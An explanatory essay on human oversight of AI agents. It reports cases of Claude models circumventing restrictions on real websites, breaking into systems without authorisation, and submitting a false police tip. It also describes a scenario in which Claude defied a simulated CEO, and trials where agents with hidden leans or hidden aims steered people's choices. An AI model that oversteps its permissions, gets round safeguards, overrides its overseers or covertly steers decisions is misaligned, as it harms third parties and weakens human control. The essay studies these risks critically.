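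Agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models are harder to observe, because Anthropic sees their individual actions but can't group them into sessions. Anthropic used Claude to classify almost a million of those actions. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. That second share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, since manual checks showed that Claude sometimes saw involvement where there was none. But they also leave out any review that customers do later, where Anthropic can't see it.

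Use has kept growing. Anthropic later reported average use of 20 hours a week, based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Approving every action for that long would leave a person little time for other work.

### Claude's actions on real websites

All these figures describe permission that people knowingly gave. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gone beyond its permission on real websites, during evaluations and in the company's own use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases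 had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

Most of the cases were what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A person had still set the goal, so these cases are evidence about permission and its enforcement, not about goals of Claude's own.

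The best-known case was a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a site where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in and submitted a form there. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), it wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields blank.

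The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police. Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after Claude had sent it. The police department responded that such cases involve grieving families, and that technology companies must take every necessary step to keep false information from reaching law enforcement.

The tip doesn't fit the pattern of persistence very well, since nothing in the task as reported blocked Claude. Anthropic had asked Claude to invent tasks and perform them, and on this page performing one meant giving the police false information. A person doing the same job would probably have stopped before submitting the form, if they filled it in at all. The harness allowed Claude to submit it without anyone's approval.

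Similar delays occurred in four earlier cases, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 records of tests. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, because the first search had missed a set of records. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. An observer on Feng and colleagues' scale is supposed to be able to switch the agent off, but at this volume people often find out what an agent did only after it has finished.

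Anthropic notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off internet access for all its evaluations until it is sure it can control its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) says that the Trump administration warned AI companies to secure their systems and that OpenAI has disclosed similar incidents.

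### What talk of intentions adds

It is natural to say that Claude wanted to finish its task and looked for a way around the obstacle. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of talking in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking that stance towards a system means treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicting that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For example, a chess player who knows nothing about a program's code can still predict that it will take an undefended queen, because that is the sensible move for something that wants to win.

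Dennett argued that if treating a system as having beliefs and goals predicts its behaviour reliably and across many situations, then the system does have them in the only sense that matters. He imagined Martians who could predict every physical movement of a stockbroker placing an order. They would still miss something real, because the broker could have placed the same order by telephoning, writing or nodding to a colleague. Only someone who knew what the broker wanted would see what those movements had in common.

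The October cases partly share this structure. Running commands on a server and avoiding a fee involve very different actions, but both can be described as ways to finish a blocked task. An operator who sees this pattern has reason to expect that an agent will look for another gap when one is closed, a prediction that a list of known methods would not support.

Dennett's account doesn't address whether an agent works internally the way a person does, and his critics think it should. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would seem to have beliefs, although it only looks up answers. Dennett replied that no such machine could exist, because the number of possible conversations is far too large. That is a fair reply about Block's machine, but it doesn't settle whether a network that has learned from billions of pages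 of human writing has beliefs.

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan argues that when a model completes "the country to the south of Rwanda is" with "Burundi", it is predicting a likely word, which is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. He thinks words like "knows" and "believes" encourage people to expect the model to do whatever else a person with that knowledge could do. The words fit somewhat better for an agent that can look at a map and correct itself than for a model that only completes sentences.

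The false tip shows how the language can mislead. A person who submitted it would either have believed they had seen a suspect or meant to deceive the police, but neither is a plausible account of what Haiku 4.5 did. A simpler explanation is that the model had a form to fill in and produced the kind of text that people write in such forms. Looking for a motive would waste time, because the cause can be found quickly by checking what the model had been told to do.

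Explaining an agent's actions by its beliefs is more useful when the explanation can be tested. In the four earlier break-ins, Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. If Claude acted as it did because it believed the instructions, it should hold back when told the truth. A later case suggests that this belief can't be the only explanation. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5, it turned on internet access deliberately. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model still took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The model may have thought the real systems were part of the exercise, but a belief that it was offline is a less likely explanation.

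The intentional stance also depends on the system being fairly rational, so it works poorly for some of the agents described earlier. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured whichever pair of headphones it viewed first, which nobody could have deduced from the goal of buying good ones without studying the model itself.

Another risk of attributing intentions to an agent is that people will blame it for what happens. "Claude lied to the police" leaves out the people who let a model invent tasks and perform them on randomly chosen live web pages. Saying that Claude pursued a goal is harmless, and often useful, if it helps those people predict what the agent will do next, but they are still responsible.

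### Narrow permissions

The most direct way to limit an agent is to restrict what it can access. A harness can give a shopping agent access to only one shop and a prepaid card with $60 on it. The agent then can't spend more than $60, whatever its goals and however badly it reasons. This works even if nobody understands the model, which is a considerable advantage because it is hard to determine a network's reasons from its text or its internal activity.

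Limiting an agent's access makes it less useful. An agent confined to one shop can't find a better deal in another, and somebody has to work out beforehand what each task requires. Similarly, when Anthropic disconnects its evaluations from live websites, it learns less about how Claude behaves on them.

A harder problem is that permissions rarely match what people mean to allow. Permission to use a web browser normally includes permission to submit forms, including the one in Philadelphia. Settings also fail, as in the simulation that turned out to have an internet connection. And an agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle will find gaps that a less persistent user would miss. These are reasons to enforce limits outside the agent, at the bank or the network, rather than rely on its cooperation, and to check that those limits hold.

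### Approval before irreversible acts

A harness can let an agent act without approval until it is about to do something irreversible. In Anthropic's sample, only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask for approval about four times. If it had to ask before every action, users would probably stop reading the requests.

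The saving depends on recognising irreversible actions before they happen. Sending a tip to the police takes one click, just like moving to the next page of search results, and the harness has to distinguish the two. Claude produced the 0.8% figure by classifying actions from their context, so it may have misclassified some. A needless approval request wastes a few seconds, while a missed one can result in a customer or a police department receiving something the user never agreed to send. A cautious designer would therefore accept many needless requests, which brings back some of the burden. How much protection approval gives also depends on how closely people look at the requests they receive.

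Anthropic argues against laws that would require approval of every action, because they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It prefers rules based on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its evidence covers what experienced programmers choose to do rather than accidents prevented. The argument is still sound against requiring approval for everything, but it is much weaker against a rule limited to irreversible actions, because intervening afterwards can't undo them.

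### Trained dispositions

Developers can also try to train a model to limit itself. Permissions and approval rules cover only the situations that someone foresaw, whereas a trained disposition can also apply in others. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its general-access Claude models. It consists largely of explanations, with firm rules for a few especially dangerous matters. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that a model's values may be flawed without the model or its developers knowing, and people would then need to be able to correct it.

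In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be wary of reasoning its way to the conclusion that a safeguard doesn't apply when a task is blocked, and says it is much better to report that the task can't be done than to get around the safeguard. Anthropic also asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

Some evidence suggests that Claude limits its own autonomy in ordinary use. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. These figures count stops regardless of their importance,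 so an agent that asks about the layout of a page but bypasses an access restriction without asking would still score well.

The October cases are the obvious objection, but the false tip does not test the new constitution because Haiku 4.5 came out before it. However, Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, an article for a Ukrainian news site, that Anthropic has said its alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Most office agents need those skills.

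Dispositions can also conflict with the wishes of the person in charge. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated version of the company's chief executive looked at the evidence and told Claude to stop raising the matter. Claude continued, and helped an employee blow the whistle. The researchers built the scenario to produce a conflict, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. Some people would regard the behaviour as admirable, but a company that trains an agent to do the right thing gives it a reason to disobey managers, who can't be sure the agent will agree with them about what is right. Permissions don't have this problem, because they don't rely on the agent's judgement.

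### Legal duties of human oversight

Lawmakers can require human oversight whether or not a company finds it worthwhile. The European Union's AI Act requires it for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

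These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Since 2018, EU data protection law has already given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions made by a machine without human involvement if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects.

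Companies have to provide staff and training, and their decisions take longer. The more serious objection is that the law classifies systems mainly by their purpose, while the risk from an agent depends on what it can access. Shopping agents, coding agents and programs that try out tasks on random web pages would usually fall outside the high-risk category. None of the October cases began as a decision about someone's job or loan. It is also easier to require a company by law to appoint an overseer than to make the overseer effective.

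### The argument against building fully autonomous agents

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at the AI company Hugging Face, would set a stricter limit on autonomy. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), they argue that the risk to people grows as users hand over more control. An agent that can only choose between prepared tools can make only certain kinds of mistake, while one that can write and run its own code without limits can make mistakes that its developers never considered and nobody is in a position to catch. Mitchell and colleagues point to false warnings of nuclear attack, which people identified by checking other sources before anyone acted. They accept partial autonomy if people keep control.

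Such a ban would rule out any work that is too fast, too long or too remote for people to supervise. It would also need a workable boundary, which is not obvious. For example, coding agents already write and run programs, often with automatic approval, but their users can interrupt them.

Autonomy and risk don't always rise together. Anthropic had Claude score groups of actions for both, from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 2.9 and 4.8. What an agent can affect seems to matter at least as much to risk as how freely it acts, which is an argument for controlling access to laboratories and bank accounts before restricting autonomy in general.

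That comparison does not refute Mitchell and colleagues' argument, however. People presumably allow more autonomy where mistakes do little harm, so safe tasks would have high autonomy scores even if autonomy made every task riskier. To test the argument, researchers would have to vary autonomy while keeping the task the same, for example by letting one group of laboratory agents move chemicals freely and requiring approval for another. It would be safer to start with a low-risk task, such as sending meeting reminders.

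## Whether human reviewers still make the decision

Human approval limits an agent only if the reviewer would sometimes decide differently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. The paper behind that article, *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial of this assumption in which fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code, running on the 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8.

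### An analysis with several defensible answers

The analysts had to evaluate an advisory service run by a fictional farming cooperative. The board would decide whether to extend or end the service based on whether it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board did not define productivity. Members chose whether to join, and about 40% did, so the analysts also had to separate the effect of the advice from other differences between farms.

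This left each analyst with four analytical decisions and a final recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | yield per hectare | yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method | compare changes over time at farms that joined and farms that didn't | compare the two groups directly, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | those that joined | the whole membership |
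| Weighting | every farm counts equally | bigger producers count more |
| Recommendation | extend the service | end it |

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, each analytical decision could move the estimate by several percentage points. The threshold was 3% to 4%, so two competent analysts could reach opposite recommendations from the same data without either making a mistake. They could also compromise by recommending a one-year trial.

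### Why a coin flip reveals influence

Studies of overreliance on AI usually count how often people accept a wrong recommendation, which only works if there is a right one. Herdağdelen and colleagues instead used a coin flip, for every participant and every decision, to set which option the agent would favour, called its lean. They gave the agent hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option, but to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flips.

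Suppose 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare whatever the agent favoured. Because a coin flip decides which measure the agent favours, the agent would agree with half of them (35% of all analysts) and with half of the 30% who prefer the other measure (15%). Choices would then match the agent's preference 50% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the match rate would be 50% however popular each measure was, so a higher rate means the agent influenced the choice.

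In the trial, participants chose the option their agent favoured in 86% of the analytical decisions. The researchers' main measure of influence was the difference between the two groups that the coin created:

share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B ≈ 86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

Assuming nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, about 72% of the choices would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

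### A weaker direct effect on the recommendation

The researchers publicly registered four measures in their analysis plan. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the agent's lean had no effect.

| Registered measure | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
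| Switching away from a side already taken | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

The first two effects are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the other two could be. By a standard approximation, a p-value of 0.069 puts the effect on the final recommendation between about −1 and 35 points. The trial was too small to tell whether the agent's last piece of advice had no effect or a substantial one.

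KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, adds that the researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. It also gives the figure behind the switching result. Participants who had already taken a side changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, which implies a rate of about 7% when it agreed. This result comes from a minority of the decisions, because in 77% of them the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a side.

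The agents may still have had considerable influence on the recommendation, even though the direct effect on it was weak. In an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan, the researchers predicted each participant's recommendation from the four analytical leans alone, leaving out people who did not clearly recommend extending or ending the service. The predictions were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

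The likely explanation is that once an analyst has accepted the agent's measure, method, coverage and weighting, the resulting estimate is either above or below the board's threshold, which leaves little to argue about. The 82% comes from fewer than 50 recommendations on one task, so another trial could produce a noticeably different figure. Even so, a reviewer who examines only the final recommendation probably misses the earlier choices that largely determine it.

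### What the analysts remembered and how they explained it

After the task, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

People who leave out the agent are not necessarily being dishonest, since someone who is asked why they chose yield per hectare will naturally give reasons for using it rather than say where they heard them. Still, a manager reading those answers would have little idea how much the agent had contributed. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, a data scientist's commentary on the trial, Turner (2026) concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Participants' confidence was no better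 a guide to that influence. KIberblick reports that those who always followed their agent were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else.

People overlook influences on their judgement without AI too, as the stocking experiment showed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which researchers gave students and estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as they swayed the students. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly said they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

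### Whether it was reasonable to follow the agent

The 86% could have an innocent explanation. If two methods are equally defensible and a well-informed colleague makes a good case for one, an analyst can accept it and spend the time on something else. Many participants probably had no opinion before they saw the agent's advice, so they didn't abandon a view of their own. The trial also had no group advised by a human colleague, so it can't show that people defer to AI more than they would to a person.

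This explanation accounts for much of the result, but equally defensible options can still differ in ways that matter. Giving big producers more weight changes whose gains the board hears about, and a farmer may care more about yield per unit of cost than yield per hectare. An analyst can reasonably accept the agent's argument after considering the alternative, but in 39% of decisions the participants neither took a position nor asked for one. The agents rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

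If the innocent explanation is right, people should also stop following advice when one option is clearly better. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes how Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested something close to this. They asked 233 people to rate four options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. One option was designed to be best, but some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse one.

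Those advisers raised the share of people who preferred an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Adding established influence tactics to the hidden aim did not reliably increase the effect. In the financial decisions, 87% of people called the adviser with only a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. The choices were hypothetical, the participants were not acting as experts, and some of the inferior options were products that did not exist, which is hard to discover from a conversation. The experiment shows that people follow bad advice as well as good, but it does not show that the analysts would have accepted a method they could see was wrong.

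### Expertise and errors

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report on the trial. The trial had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Expertise did seem to help in a study where answers could be wrong. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but finished less of the test. The two findings are compatible, because an expert looking for errors won't find one in a defensible choice.

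Records of software development also suggest that people do not simply approve agents' work without checking it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that after a firm adopted coding agents, reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to more revisions. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive among 669 developers. But reviews changed in the same way among developers whose projects had no agents, so the agents were probably not the cause. However, code is easier to check than a choice between two defensible methods.

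Working with an agent may even have improved the analyses. Eleven other analysts in Anthropic's study chose to work without AI. Serious flaws appeared in 55% of their analyses, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. This comparison is far weaker than the randomised one because the analysts chose their own group and 55% of 11 is only six people. The result also favours a product that Anthropic sells. Even if the agent did reduce mistakes, the analyses could still contain less of the analysts' own judgement.

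### How far the trial applies to ordinary work

The trial used a single task with artificial data. The participants knew the statistical methods but not the farming business, and analysts who knew the business might have had firmer views about what to measure. The researchers also told the agent to take a side. An agent that laid out both options would presumably have had less influence, but the trial did not test one.

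Even with no assigned lean, the agent favoured certain options, choosing the same five in 91% of runs. The trial used coin flips to push analysts in different directions, but in ordinary use the same model would push nearly all of them the same way. A board that consulted five analysts might then mistake their agreement for five independent judgements. The researchers warn that this kind of false consensus could also weaken reviews of AI safety.

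### Believing that AI decides by reason

People's beliefs about how AI makes decisions may make them more willing to defer to it. *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, summarises three experiments with over 800 participants, which they published in 2026. On a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason), participants rated AI's way of deciding at 8.35 and a typical person's at 4.33. The gap remained when a second group rated reason and feeling separately.

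The third experiment tested whether this belief changes what people do. Participants played the ultimatum game for real money, and the other player offered them 10 cents of a dollar. Of those who believed the offer came from an AI, 49.2% accepted, compared with 37.5% of those who believed it came from a person. The people who thought they were dealing with an AI therefore came closer to the rational benchmark.

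Vijayakumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the belief that AI is driven by reason, because a statistical analysis linked that belief to acceptance. The researchers assigned the opponent at random but not the belief, so there could be other explanations, such as a low offer feeling less insulting when it comes from a machine. Accepting 10 cents is also different from accepting advice, and no one measured this belief among Anthropic's analysts.

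If people defer to agents because they expect them to be purely rational, they are wrong about agents like the one that chose headphones based on the order in which it viewed them.

### Approval and a measure of deference

Human approval still limits an agent when the reviewer can recognise a bad action. Anyone asked to approve a false tip to the police could have refused it without weighing two statistical methods. Approval is much weaker when the agent has already shaped the question, as it had by the time the analysts reached their recommendation. Checking the numbers doesn't always help either. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reports that telling agents to look for defensible results that supported a hypothesis about immigration changed Claude Code's verdicts but not its estimates. A reviewer who checked only the estimates would have missed the change.

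Organisations usually measure oversight by whether someone approved the work, and sometimes by how often reviewers reject it. A low rejection rate could mean either that the agent is good or that no human is deciding. It is more useful to measure how much the agent's recommendation changes what reviewers choose. With the staff's general consent, a company could randomly vary which of two acceptable options its agent recommends in a sample of low-stakes decisions, then compare how often reviewers choose an option when the agent recommends it and when it recommends the other. A gap near zero would mean that reviewers decide independently of the agent, and a gap near 100 percentage points would mean that the agent decides.

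Reviewers should follow good advice, so a large gap isn't always a problem. The company would therefore also need cases in which the agent recommends a clearly worse option, to see whether reviewers follow its advice less often. Without such cases, a team that rejected advice at random would appear to be using independent judgment.

Reviewers could also write down their own choice before seeing the agent's. That would show how often they switch, and it would let them first choose without the agent's influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's view first or give the best argument for each option, though they did not test whether either reduces deference.

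All of this takes time, and Nesta, a British innovation charity whose analysts use coding agents, points out that checking findings takes longer for a team that hasn't explored the problem itself. A company can't do this for every decision, so it has to choose which ones need a person's own judgement. In the farming task, those would have included deciding what to count as productivity, which came well before there was a recommendation to sign.
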